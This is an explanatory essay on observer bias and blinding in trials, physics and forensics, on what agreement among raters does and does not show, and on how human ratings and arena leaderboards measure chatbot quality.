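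Wood could test the reports without knowing whether N-rays existed, by checking whether they changed when the prism was removed. They were the same with or without the prism, so their likelihood ratio was 1 and they were no evidence about what the prism did to the rays.

*Confirmation Bias in Studies of Nestmate Recognition* lists conditions that make observations more prone to bias, including a subject that is hard to perceive, a subjective assessment, and an observer with an interest in the result. Blondlot's experiments met all three. The paper also cites psychological studies in which two-thirds of the recording errors favoured the observer's hypothesis. Only about half would have done so if the errors had been random.

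Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out the answers with his hoof. A commission of experts watched him in 1904 and found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then had people ask Hans questions whose answers they did not know, for instance by showing him a card they had not looked at. Hans nearly always failed. Pfungst worked out that questioners leaned forward a little to watch the hoof and straightened up slightly when the taps reached the right number. They did not know they were doing this, but Hans had learned to stop when they straightened up.

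The spectators had counted the taps correctly, so blinding them would not have helped. The error arose earlier, when the questioner's knowledge affected what the horse did. Blondlot, by contrast, made his error while observing. An experimenter therefore has to work out where knowledge could bias the result before deciding whom to blind.

### Whom to blind

In a drug trial, knowing who received the drug could bias the patients, the staff who treat them, the assessors who record their condition and the analysts who process the data. Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, distinguish two biases that this knowledge can cause. Performance bias arises when people behave differently because they know, as when a nurse gives extra attention to patients on the new drug. Detection bias arises when an assessor records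 the same condition differently because they know who received the drug. Blinding only the assessor prevents detection bias but not performance bias.

Experimenters' expectations can bias what they record or change how their subjects actually perform, and the two effects can be hard to tell apart afterwards. Holman, Head and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences*, describe an experiment in which students tested rats in a maze. Some students believed their rats had been bred to be good at mazes, and others believed theirs had been bred to be bad at them, but all the rats were ordinary ones assigned at random. The students who believed they had good rats recorded better performances. They may have timed or counted generously, or they may have handled their rats more gently, so that the animals really did better.

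Patients who report their own pain are assessors as well as participants. Moustgaard and colleagues cite a review of 12 trials that randomly divided patients into blinded and unblinded groups. In trials of complementary and alternative medicine, lack of blinding exaggerated patient-reported benefits by 0.56 standard deviations.

An analyst who knows which group is which can check the results as they arrive and stop collecting data once the difference is statistically significant, or drop an inconvenient measurement as an outlier. Holman and colleagues point out that both are much harder for someone who works blind. The term "double-blind" doesn't specify who was blinded, and researchers use it inconsistently. *Reporting animal research*, a guide to reporting experiments on animals, therefore asks researchers to state who knew the group assignments at each stage, from allocation to data analysis.

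### Two assessors for the same patients

The most direct way to measure detection bias is to have a blinded and an unblinded assessor judge the same patients. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) analysed 21 trials that had done this, with 4,391 patients. The outcomes were yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a wound had healed, and most were subjective.

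The result of such a trial is usually an odds ratio, which is the odds of failure with the treatment divided by the odds without it. The further it falls below 1, the better the treatment looks. On average, the unblinded assessors' odds ratios were 0.64 times those of the blinded assessors, an exaggeration of 36%. For example, if blinded assessments gave an odds ratio of 0.80, unblinded assessments would give about 0.51. The 0.64 figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.43 to 0.96.

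The unblinded assessors were generous to everyone, but especially to the treated groups. They recorded 18% fewer failures than blinded assessors in the control groups (563 instead of 686) and 35% fewer in the treated groups (421 instead of 649). Equal generosity to both would have distorted the comparison much less, just as Ruth would still choose the same answer if she gave each of her two options an extra point.

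In the 12 trials with data on agreement, the two assessors gave the same verdict for a median of 78% of patients. Reclassifying a median of 3% of patients would have removed the bias. In one trial of treatments for multiple sclerosis, reclassifying two patients out of 140 would have been enough. Disagreements that go in both directions largely cancel out, but a few that all favour the treatment can change the result. High agreement between assessors is therefore poor evidence that none of them is biased.

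A second review, *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2013), covered 16 trials in which assessors rated patients on a scale. Blinded assessors found an average benefit of 0.34 standard deviations. Unblinded assessors found a benefit 0.23 standard deviations larger, an exaggeration of 68% (confidence interval 14% to 230%). The largest discrepancy came from a trial of a wrinkle filler, where blinded assessors found a benefit of 0.47 standard deviations and unblinded assessors found one of 1.57. Yet the scale used in that trial had scored 0.87 in a test of agreement between raters, where 1 is perfect agreement.

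Some of this difference may have had causes other than blinding. In the wrinkle trial, the unblinded assessor examined patients in person while the blinded ones looked at photographs, which might fail to show a real improvement. In the six trials where both assessors used the same kind of procedure, the average exaggeration was 0.09 standard deviations, and its confidence interval included zero. In the other ten, it was 0.30. The intervals overlap, so this doesn't prove that the photographs caused the difference, but it is a reason to treat the 68% figure with caution.

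The bias also varied greatly between trials, and sometimes went in the opposite direction. In one trial in the 2012 review, which compared a new pill with an older intravenous version of the same drug, the unblinded assessors seem to have favoured the intravenous version. Conscientious assessors may also overcompensate for the bias they expect in themselves. For such reasons, Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against using the average bias they found as a correction factor. Increasing every unblinded odds ratio to undo a 36% exaggeration would correct some trials too little and make others less accurate.

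### Comparisons between different studies

Few trials use two sets of assessors, so other researchers have compared blinded studies with separate, unblinded ones. Holman and colleagues compared 83 pairs of evolutionary biology studies, each pairing a blinded study with an unblinded one on a similar question. The effect was larger in the unblinded study in 53 pairs, and effects in unblinded studies were about 27% larger on average after statistical adjustment.

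Holman and colleagues also used software to search thousands of life-science papers for the word "blind" and its variants, and for p-values. Papers without such words had a higher proportion of statistically significant results, but they detected no difference among p-values reported as exact numbers. The software could not reliably separate experiments that should have been blind from those that didn't need to be, which probably made a real effect harder to detect. Neither comparison can show that blinding caused the difference, since scientists who work blind may be more careful in other ways.

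Moustgaard and colleagues made a larger comparison in medicine, using 142 meta-analyses that covered 1,153 trials. Each meta-analysis combined several trials of similar treatments, and they compared the blinded and unblinded trials within it. For subjective outcomes, trials with unblinded assessors gave odds ratios 1.01 times those of trials with blinded assessors (95% credible interval 0.86 to 1.18), so there was no sign that unblinded trials exaggerated treatment effects on average. They also found no clear effect of blinding patients or staff, though those estimates were less precise.

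### Why the answers differ

The blinded and unblinded assessors in Hróbjartsson and colleagues' trials saw the same patients, whereas Moustgaard and colleagues compared trials that could differ in many ways besides blinding. In unblinded trials, for example, researchers may enrol a wider range of patients and check less strictly that they take their medicine. Suppose a strict, blinded trial of a drug gives an odds ratio of 0.70. A looser, unblinded trial would give 0.80 if its assessors were unbiased, because more of its patients skip their tablets, but its assessors exaggerate the benefit, so it also gives 0.70. Comparing the two trials would not reveal the assessors' bias.

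Moustgaard and colleagues accept that this could have happened, but they expect most other flaws of unblinded trials to exaggerate the effect of blinding instead. They adjusted separately for several differences between the trials, including size, and the results hardly changed.

Mistakes in classifying trials would also hide an effect. When the report of a placebo-controlled drug trial said "double-blind", the researchers counted its assessors as blinded unless the report stated otherwise. Some of those assessors may have known or guessed who was receiving the drug. The choice of meta-analyses also matters, because each had to include both blinded and unblinded trials. This excluded fields where everyone blinds because they consider it essential.

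The trials with two sets of assessors are unrepresentative in a different way. Most of those in the 2012 review tested surgery or other procedures, and 17 of the 21 had clearly subjective outcomes, so their results may not apply to ordinary drug trials. If assessors' hopes generally distort trials, the distortion should be worst for the most subjective outcomes, but Moustgaard and colleagues saw no such pattern. Their estimate for those outcomes was 1.10, in the opposite direction to the expected distortion, though the interval ran from 0.75 to 1.63.

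Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, combined 47 studies. Where blinded and unblinded assessors judged outcomes in the same trials, the unblinded odds ratios were 0.86 times the blinded ones (interval 0.81 to 0.92), a much smaller exaggeration than 36%. An average ratio of 0.90 would lie within this interval and the intervals from the 2012 review and Moustgaard and colleagues, so the results conflict less than they appear to.

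The trials with two assessors are better evidence on the narrower question of whether knowing the treatment can bias a verdict, because fewer other things differ. They show that this knowledge can bias a verdict, sometimes by a lot, but the evidence that it does so in most trials is weak. Moustgaard and colleagues did not recommend giving up blinding, and doing so would be odd when the bias in a particular trial is so hard to predict.

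### Hiding the result from the analyst

Physicists often take their readings by machine, but they still decide which data to discard, which corrections to make and when to stop looking for mistakes. They may stop looking if a result agrees with the accepted value, but will probably search for an error if it disagrees, and may well find one. Each correction could be justified, but mistakes that bring the result closer to the accepted value would be more likely to go uncorrected.

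Blind analysis prevents this by hiding the answer until the physicists have settled their method. In the 1930s Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass with an apparatus whose result depended on a certain angle. He asked the machinist to make the angle about 340 degrees but not to tell him the exact value. He did not measure it precisely until he had finished the rest of the analysis.

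Physicists now often have a computer add a secret number to the result. Suppose an experiment gives 10.2 in summer and 10.4 in winter, the accepted value is 10.0, and the secret number is 3.7. The screen shows 13.9 and 14.1. Because the secret number is the same for both seasons, the team can still see that they differ by 0.2 and look for the reason. But the team cannot tell whether a correction brings the result closer to the accepted value. When they have agreed on the method, they subtract the 3.7 and publish what they get.

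The Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab, a US physics laboratory, did something similar with its clock. The experiment measures how fast muons, heavier relatives of the electron, wobble in a magnetic field. Two people outside the collaboration set the clock to a slightly wrong rate and kept the exact rate secret. The physicists learned the rate in 2021, after agreeing that the analysis of their first data was ready.

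A hidden offset does not correct a fault in the apparatus, which remains after the team subtracts the offset. If the team discovers a real mistake after seeing the answer, they should correct it and tell readers that they did so after the blinding ended.

### Revealing information in stages

Forensic examiners need some information about a suspect, because their task is often to compare his fingerprint or DNA with a sample from the crime scene. But they may also learn that he has confessed, or that a colleague has already declared a match.

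In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. In a later experiment, Itiel Dror and colleagues gave each of five experienced examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had judged to be a match years before, but said it was the pair from the Mayfield error. Only one still called the pair a match. The sample was very small, and examiners sometimes change their verdicts without any such story, so the result shows that context may matter but not how often it does.

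In 2008, Dan Krane and colleagues proposed a procedure for DNA evidence called sequential unmasking. The examiner interprets the sample from the crime scene and records her conclusions before she sees the suspect's profile. Samples from crime scenes are often incomplete or mixed, so if she already knew the suspect's profile, she might read an ambiguous mark as the one that would match him. Later versions of the procedure let her revise her first reading but require her to record the change.

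Hiding a confession from the DNA examiner prevents the court from counting it twice. The confession is evidence of guilt, but the court will hear about it anyway. Suppose the odds of guilt start at 1 to 1, the confession multiplies them by 4, and the DNA alone would multiply them by 5. The correct odds are then 20 to 1. If the examiner lets the confession strengthen her report, so that the report multiplies the odds by 20 instead of 5, and the court then counts the confession again, the odds become 80 to 1.

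### When blinding fails or is not enough

People can guess what an experimenter has hidden. In a 2018 acupuncture trial that used needles which did not pierce the skin as the sham treatment, 68% of patients and 83% of acupuncturists correctly identified which treatment they had received or given. Suppose an assessor adds *b* points to every patient who he thinks had the real treatment, and guesses correctly for a fraction *g* of the patients in each group. He adds an average of *gb* to the treated group and (1 − *g*)*b* to the control group, so the treated group's unfair advantage is

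*gb* − (1 − *g*)*b* = (2*g* − 1)*b*.

If he guesses at random, *g* is 0.5 and the advantage disappears. If he guesses correctly 68% of the time, the advantage is 0.36*b*. At 83% it is 0.66*b*, so blinding would have removed only about a third of the bias. If a treatment works very well, people may guess correctly because the patients have recovered, so a high rate of correct guesses doesn't always mean that the procedure was badly designed.

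Sometimes the cue is part of what the judge has to examine. An X-ray of a broken bone, for example, may show the implant that a surgeon used. Researchers can occasionally hide the cue. Hróbjartsson and colleagues cite a study in which X-rays of hip fractures were digitally altered to disguise the type of implant. In other cases, anyone watching the subject can see the treatment. *EthoCRED*, a guide to evaluating studies of how chemicals affect animal behaviour, accepts that blinding may then be impossible and does not treat an unblinded study as automatically unreliable. The experimenter can still have someone else analyse the data blind.

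Hiding information can also make a judge less accurate. A pathologist who doesn't know a patient's history may miss a subtle sign on a slide because she doesn't know what to look for. A reasonable compromise is for her to record what she sees, then read the history and look again. Others can then see whether her second verdict rests on something visible in the slide or only on what she has been told.

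Even perfect blinding doesn't remove a bias towards features that the judge is meant to perceive. Many orchestras hold auditions behind a screen so that the panel cannot see who is playing. If the panel overrates loud players, the screen won't correct this, because the panel still has to hear the music. A weaker violinist may then win by playing loudly, and anyone who checks the procedure will find that the screen worked as intended.

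## When do several observers correct one another?

Judges can correct one another only where their errors differ. Suppose an orchestra distrusts its audition panel and appoints more judges. If some of them overrate loud players and others overrate quiet ones, their errors will partly cancel. But if they all overrate loud players, a larger panel will probably choose the same violinist by a bigger majority. Astronomers ran into this problem when they tried to agree on when a star crossed a thread in the telescope's eyepiece.

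### The personal equation

To find a star's position, an eighteenth-century astronomer watched it drift past a thread in his telescope's eyepiece while listening to a clock, and estimated the time of the crossing to a fraction of a second. In 1796 Nevil Maskelyne, Britain's Astronomer Royal, dismissed his assistant David Kinnebrook because Kinnebrook's times differed from his own. Museums Victoria reports the complaint that the assistant had a "vicious way" of observing the crossings too late, by as much as a second. But Maskelyne would have found the same difference if he had been recording the crossings a second early himself.

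About two decades later, the German astronomer Friedrich Wilhelm Bessel compared his observations of several stars with an assistant's and found that he was more than a second ahead. He announced the effect in 1823, but Hoffmann (2007) points out in *Constant differences* that Bessel never called it the "personal equation", the name astronomers later gave it.

Rogers's *On the Variability of Personal Equation in Transit Observations* defines two kinds of personal equation. An observer's absolute personal equation is the interval that habitually passes between a star's actual crossing and the time he records. The relative personal equation of two observers is the difference between their absolute ones. Suppose one astronomer records stars 0.8 seconds later than another. He may be 0.8 seconds late while his colleague is exactly right, or they may be 1.0 and 0.2 seconds late. Comparing them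 with a third astronomer would not show which is the case, because adding the same half-second to everyone's error leaves the differences between them unchanged.

Astronomers could work out how far east one observatory was of another from the difference between the local times at which the same star crossed overhead, so any delay common to both observers cancelled out. If one observer was a second slower than the other, the result would be wrong by about 460 metres at the equator. The two observers could correct for this by timing the same stars at one telescope and subtracting the difference between their times.

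To find an observer's absolute personal equation, astronomers needed a star whose true crossing time they knew. In 1887 Christie described, in *Description of the Personal Equation Machine of the Royal Observatory, Greenwich*, how the observatory had made artificial ones. Clockwork carried a plate along rails in front of the telescope, and daylight shining through pinholes in the plate looked like stars of different brightness. As a pinhole reached the position of each thread, two platinum studs touched, automatically recording the true time. The observer timed the crossing in the usual way, and the gap between the two times was his absolute personal equation.

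Christie could also vary the artificial star's speed, direction and brightness to see whether the observer's delay changed. The same delay for every star leaves their measured relative positions correct, but a longer delay for faint stars would shift their measured positions relative to those of bright stars.

Somebody still had to line up the studs with the threads by eye. For this, Christie used an eyepiece with a prism that reversed the image, so a habit of placing the thread too far to one side would produce an error in the opposite direction. The machine replaced a difficult judgement about a moving star with an easier one about a stationary point.

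If the developer has Ruth and another rater score the same answers, he is in Bessel's position. He may learn that Ruth scores them a point higher than her colleague does, but not which rater is right. To find that out, he needs answers with trusted scores, which would serve the same purpose as Christie's artificial stars.

### How shared error limits an average

Comparing raters doesn't reveal an error they all make, and averaging their scores doesn't remove it. Most raters may also share errors that vary from one answer to the next. For example, everyone who doesn't know the rule may give two points too many to an answer that confidently states the wrong deadline, while an answer with a clumsy opening may get two points too few.

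The correlation *r* measures how far two raters' errors go up and down together, once their average bias has been subtracted. It is 0 if there is no such tendency and 1 if their errors match exactly. If *n* raters all have the same variance and each pair has the same correlation, then

variance of their average = variance × (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*).

Squaring the average error gives a sum of *n*² products, divided by *n*². In *n* of these products, a rater's error is multiplied by itself, and each of these averages out to the variance. The other *n*(*n* − 1) products multiply the errors of two different raters, and each averages out to *r* times the variance. Adding up these averages and dividing by *n*² gives the formula.

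In the earlier example, Ruth's scores had a bias of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, so her mean squared error was 1² + 2² = 5. Suppose the developer averages the scores of sixteen raters with the same bias and standard deviation as Ruth. If their other errors are independent, *r* is 0 and the variance falls from 4 to 4/16 = 0.25. The mean squared error is then 1.25, of which the bias contributes 1.

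If *r* is 0.5, the variance falls only to 4 × (0.5 + 0.5/16) = 2.125, and the mean squared error is 3.125. The developer has paid sixteen people but reduced the variance only as much as about 1.9 independent raters would have. Hiring more would never bring the mean squared error below 3. Four raters whose errors had a correlation of 0.1 would do better, with a mean squared error of 2.3.

Raters with opposite biases can be especially useful. Suppose Sam admires the rival company, and his habits mirror Ruth's. He says "A is better" with probability 0.15 when A is better and 0.05 when B is. Assume that A and B are equally likely to be better, and that once it is fixed which one is better, Ruth's and Sam's verdicts are independent. If both say "A is better", the odds are

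(0.95 ÷ 0.85) × (0.15 ÷ 0.05) ≈ 3.4,

which is a probability of about 77%. Two raters with Ruth's bias who agreed on A would raise it only to about 56%. Most of the improvement comes from Sam, whose verdict alone would have raised it to 75%, because he seldom prefers A without a reason.

### When a majority is more accurate than its members

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published the best-known argument for trusting majorities. His jury theorem concerns a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, and their votes are independent, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows.

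Suppose each voter has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. With three voters, the chance that all are right is 0.6³ = 0.216, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right about 65% of the time. With 101 voters, it is right about 98% of the time.

If each voter has only a 40% chance of being right, then by the same arithmetic, adding voters makes the group more likely to choose the wrong answer. A majority vote among three people is right 35% of the time, and among 101 people only about 2%.

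The votes must also be independent, meaning that once the correct answer is fixed, whether one voter is right makes no difference to the chance that another is. If 101 people talk before voting and all follow the first speaker, the majority is right only as often as that speaker, 60% of the time. Votes can also fail to be independent when the voters never meet, because they may have read the same newspaper or be misled by the same feature of an answer.

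A majority vote can also be less accurate than the individual raters, even when each rater is right more than half the time on average. Suppose that in every 100 comparisons of chatbots, 40 are easy and every rater gets them right. In the other 60, the worse answer sounds more confident, and each rater has a 25% chance of choosing correctly. Each rater is then right 55% of the time. But the majority vote of a large group will be right on the 40 easy comparisons and wrong on nearly all the rest, so it is right only about 40% of the time. The theorem would apply only to the easy comparisons, and the raters might not know which those were.

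Even a small panel can be much more accurate than one person if its raters mostly make different mistakes, as people often do when they are careless. But the developer needs some evidence that his raters' mistakes differ in this way, and he can't get it from the size of the majority.

### Measuring agreement

Researchers often report how closely their raters agree. A simple percentage can be misleading because people sometimes agree by chance, so in 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a statistic called kappa that allows for this:

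kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose Ruth and Sam each mark 100 answers as acceptable or unacceptable. They both accept 85 and both reject 5, and each accepts 5 that the other rejects, so they agree on 90%. Each accepts 90 answers, so if they chose those answers at random, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. If each had accepted only half the answers and they had still agreed on 90%, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.8.

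Raters can have a kappa of 1 and still be wrong. Suppose two admirers of the same company compare 100 pairs of answers, with that company's answer on the left in half of them. If both always choose the company's answer, they agree every time, and kappa is 1. Kappa would still be 1 if the company's answers were all worse.

For scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, which is the share of total variance that comes from differences between the things rated. Suppose differences between answers contribute a variance of 3, differences in the raters' harshness contribute 1, and leftover noise contributes 2. The intraclass correlation is then 3/6, or 0.5. Another version leaves out harshness, since it doesn't affect how a rater ranks the answers, and gives 3/5, or 0.6.

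A shared bias can increase the intraclass correlation. If all the raters give extra points to long answers, and length is unrelated to quality, the scores of long and short answers will move further apart. Suppose this adds 2 to the variance between answers. The correlation then rises from 3/6 to 5/8, or about 0.63, although the scores have become less accurate.

Generalizability theory, developed by Lee Cronbach and his colleagues, separates several sources of variation at once. Suppose a developer wants to compare chatbots by having people score their replies. A chatbot's score has a variance of 4 across questions and 1 across raters. Ignoring other noise, the error variance would be 4 + 1/10 = 4.1 if ten raters scored one question, and 4/10 + 1 = 1.4 if one rater scored ten questions. The developer should therefore add questions before adding raters.

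This is useful when planning a study, but the calculation includes only variation in the data. If every rater overrates long answers, their shared preference will appear in the results as a real difference between chatbots. Like kappa and the intraclass correlation, the calculation measures consistency, not validity.

The developer can work out a minimum error rate from the disagreements. Ruth and Sam gave different verdicts on 10 of the 100 answers. If each answer has one correct label, one of them was wrong each time, so at least 10 of their 200 verdicts, or 5%, are wrong. But they could both have been wrong about any of the other 90 answers, so their agreement sets no useful upper limit on their errors.

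### Physicists who were too sure of their measurements

Physicists publish a value with an estimate of how far it might be from the truth. They can estimate random scatter by repeating a measurement, but estimating a systematic error they haven't found takes some judgement. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, compared past measurements and recommended values of the fundamental constants, and found that the published uncertainties were consistently too small. They likened this to the overconfidence that psychologists had found in other kinds of judgement.

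*Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (reprinted 2012) describes two cases. Robert Millikan's 1912 value for the charge of the electron turned out fifteen years later to be wrong by 0.6%, or three times his standard deviation, because he had used a faulty figure for the viscosity of air. Timing more oil drops would not have helped, since he used the same figure for all of them. In the other case, six pre-1973 measurements of a quantity in particle physics agreed reasonably well, but later and more accurate ones differed from their average by about seven standard deviations. When the paper appeared, nobody had explained the discrepancy.

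Physicists had known for some time that their error estimates could be misleading. Youden's *Systematic errors in physical constants* reports that when two laboratories measured the same constant, their results almost always differed by many times the error either had estimated. Youden suggested, half in jest, that the estimates had little to do with the real errors.

In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) tested this on a much larger scale, with 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. He took pairs of measurements of the same quantity and divided the difference between them by their combined uncertainty. For example, if one laboratory reports 80 ± 3 and another 100 ± 4, the difference is 20 and the combined uncertainty is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so they disagree by four standard uncertainties. If the errors followed the usual bell curve and the laboratories had estimated them correctly, fewer than one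 pair in a million would disagree by more than five standard uncertainties. Among measurements of seven physical constants, about 8% of pairs disagreed by that much. Newton's gravitational constant, which is very hard to measure, seems to have contributed many of the extreme disagreements.

Bailey also included studies in which several laboratories measured the same sample without knowing the expected result or one another's results. In these studies, 12% of pairs disagreed by more than five standard uncertainties, compared with 2.4% in particle physics. Some of the difference may come from what the laboratories were measuring and how skilled they were. One laboratory obviously blundered, reporting a radioactivity of about 139,000 units for a water sample whose true value was about 31. But Bailey also found that physics measurements agreed better when they were published close together in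 time. He thinks this shows that shared expectations or methods bias the results, and that removing the effect of expectations would probably reveal more disagreement.

In the early 1940s, for example, the American physicist Raymond Birge recommended a value of 299,776 kilometres per second for the speed of light, with an uncertainty of 4. The currently accepted value is about 16 kilometres per second higher. Birge later noted that eight results from six investigators, using four completely different methods, had agreed about twice as well as expected from their stated errors. He suggested that each investigator had looked for mistakes until his result came close to the value accepted at the time, and then stopped.

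Pouillet found that different types of thermometer agreed. Different methods are unlikely to have the same physical fault, but people who know what answer to expect may still make the same error unless they analyse their data blind.

Radar helped to reveal the error in the accepted speed of light. Engineers used that speed to convert the travel times of radar signals into distances, and the results disagreed with ground surveys. In 1949 Carl Aslakson calculated the speed that would remove the disagreement and got 299,792.4 kilometres per second, very close to the modern value. The ground surveys gave him distances that did not depend on the speed of light, much as Christie's platinum studs gave times that did not depend on the observer.

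Henrion and Fischhoff found one quantity for which the published uncertainties were not too small. It was a ratio between two versions of the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance, which physicists knew should equal one if all the calibrations were correct. *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* concludes that the physicists had somehow biased their measurements or calculations towards that answer. Agreement within the stated errors may therefore be another sign of bias, though it would also occur if everyone had measured well.

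*Underestimation of Hubble constant error bars* (2024) describes how highly qualified astronomers in the 1970s were convinced that they had correctly measured how fast the universe is expanding, but later work showed that they had underestimated their errors. The paper argues that there is no historical reason to assume present-day astronomers are doing better. This is a good reason to assume more uncertainty in recent measurements, but it doesn't identify a mistake in any of them or show whether any of them is too high or too low.

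### What agreement among intuitions shows

A person with a strong intuition may feel that others would share it. Nagel (2011), in *Intuitions and Experiments*, argues that this feeling is often right, but that it indicates what other people think rather than what is true. Her evidence comes mainly from the psychologist Asher Koriat.

In 1975 Koriat gave English speakers 56 pairs of opposites in Thai, Kannada and Yoruba, and asked them to guess which word had which meaning. For instance, they had to match "tuun" and "luk" with "deep" and "shallow". They were right about 53% of the time when they called their answer a wild guess, and 66% of the time when they were most confident, so their confidence seemed to track the truth.

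Koriat's next study, published in 1976, separated the pairs on which most people were right from those on which most people were wrong. For example, only 18% correctly matched two Hindi words with "sad" and "happy". Confident answers were correct more often than hesitant ones when most people were right (80% against 70%), but less often when most people were wrong (24% against 34%). People who chose the minority answer tended to be less confident, even when it was correct. Confidence had seemed to indicate accuracy in the first study because the majority was usually right.

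Koriat later explained this by supposing that people answer such a question by drawing a small sample from a large stock of considerations. They give the answer that most of the sample favours, and their confidence depends on the size of that majority. Suppose three-quarters of the stock favours one answer and a person draws seven considerations. The chance that at least six favour that answer is 44.5%, while the chance that at least six favour the other is only about 0.1%. If other people draw on a similar stock, a confident person will therefore nearly always agree with the majority, but whether they are right depends on whether the stock favours the correct answer.

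The same pattern appears in perception. Koriat showed people pairs of lines and shapes and asked which was longer or larger. In two misleading pairs, 83% and 85% of people chose the wrong one, while in two ordinary pairs, 84% and 90% chose the right one. People answered faster and more confidently when more of them agreed, whether or not they were correct, so no one could have identified the misleading pairs from the answers and confidence alone.

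Agreement can still be good evidence if the majority is usually right about questions of that kind. In Koriat's 1975 study, people did significantly better than chance on 21 pairs of words and significantly worse on 7. Someone who knew only that people largely agreed about one of those 28 pairs should have been about 75% confident that they were right. But Koriat could calculate this figure only because he knew what the words meant.

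Nobody has a similar record for philosophical cases, so Nagel relies on her view that people judge these cases with their everyday ability to tell what others think and know. People use that ability to predict what others will do, and they can learn from predictions that fail. Illusions are rare in perception, and she expects them to be rare in judgements about philosophical cases too.

Nagel, Valerie San Juan and Raymond Mar gave 222 students short stories of several kinds. In one, Wanda reads the correct time from a station clock, unaware that it stopped two days ago. Across eight stories in which someone was right by luck in this way, the students denied that the person had knowledge 67% of the time. Their answers did not vary detectably with ethnicity or gender, which supports Nagel's view that people draw on a common ability.

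In another version of the story, the clock works, but it has no second hand and Wanda only glances at it, so she couldn't have told if it had stopped. Across stories of this kind, 60% of answers denied that the person had knowledge. Nagel believes these denials are mistaken and reflect a natural illusion produced by the same ability. If she is right, most of the students were wrong about Wanda's working clock, yet they agreed about it almost as much as about the stopped one. Nagel therefore needs a reason beyond the students' agreement to trust one verdict and reject the other.

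## How far do human ratings of AI outputs measure quality?

Companies that develop language models face Nagel's difficulty on a much larger scale, because they collect millions of quick judgements of their models' answers. Even when the judgements agree, they may reflect something other than quality that most people like. But unlike philosophers, the companies can check some of the judgements, for instance by testing whether a program works.

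### How votes become a ranking

Some developers pay people to score answers, for example from 1 to 7. Others show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. Comparisons avoid the noise from some raters being harsher than others.

Public voting sites called arenas collect comparisons from volunteers. The best known, Arena, opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or for a tie. The site reveals the models' names after the vote.

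Developers use human ratings to choose, advertise and train models. In one common training method, they train a "reward model" to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. If something other than quality sways the raters, the language model will probably learn to produce more of it.

An arena can't simply rank models by the share of votes they win, because some face weaker opponents. As Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, explain, Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, which finds the set of ratings that best fits all the votes together. If *R*ₐ and *R*ᵦ are the ratings of models A and B, then

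probability that A wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*R*ᵦ − *R*ₐ)/400)).

With ratings of 1,100 and 1,000, this is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−0.25)), so A should win about 64% of its votes against B.

The ratings' predictions depend only on the differences between models. Adding 200 points to every model's rating would change no prediction, so the ratings cannot show whether even the top model's answers are any good. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let voters say that both answers were bad, and voters did so in 129 of 1,291 accepted votes. The rating formula counted each of those votes as a tie.

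### When users expect a better model

If people can see which company made a chatbot, their ratings will probably reflect what they expected of it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) tested whether such expectations persist after people use a chatbot. They had 162 people in the United States each work with one of six models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family.

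Before starting, each participant read a page that gave a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third of the participants read about the model they were about to use, a third about a better model from the same family, and a third about a worse one. Someone about to use GPT-3.5, for example, might read that it was GPT-5.

The participants then completed three tasks with the model's help. They tried to recreate a target picture, wrote a message applying for a sales job, and made up funny phrases from sets of initials, such as "Cats Request Tuna Weekends" for CRTW. Before and after the tasks, they rated the model's usefulness and ease of use on a five-point scale and its intelligence on a seven-point scale.

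Before people used the model, its description clearly affected their ratings. On average, those who expected a better model than they got rated its intelligence at 5.46, those with an accurate description at 5.33, and those who expected a worse one at 4.79. For usefulness and ease of use, the averages were 4.21, 4.05 and 3.96. After the tasks, the people who had expected too much lowered their ratings and those who had expected too little raised theirs. Morabito and colleagues report that this narrowed the gap between the groups but did not close it.

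The remaining gap is more striking because two-thirds of the people who had expected too much had used the weakest model in its family, while two-thirds of those who had expected too little had used the strongest. If everyone had ended with an accurate impression, the second group would have given the higher ratings. But the evidence for the remaining gap is weaker than for the initial one, because the main text reports a significance test only for the initial gap.

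GPT-5 scored the participants' finished work from 1 to 5. People with stronger models produced better work, by 0.44 standard deviations for each step up in the model's true rank. The description had no detectable effect (0.14 standard deviations per step, p = 0.276), but the implied 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.11 to 0.39, so it may have had a moderate effect on quality that the study was too small to detect.

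It did affect how people worked on the phrases. Those who expected too much sent more and shorter messages, often just asking the model to try again. Those who expected too little sent fewer, longer messages and built more on the model's suggestions. A description can therefore change the conversation as well as the user's opinion of it.

### Do leaderboards measure expectations?

Morabito and colleagues conclude that users' evaluations, including the votes behind public leaderboards, "measure expectation management at least as much as the model itself". They base this partly on finding that the quality of the finished work hardly predicted changes in each person's ratings of usefulness and intelligence (standardised coefficients of −0.01 and 0.11, respectively). Whether the model had met the person's expectations predicted these changes much better (0.47 and 0.50), as did gains in their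 confidence about working with the model (0.47 and 0.36).

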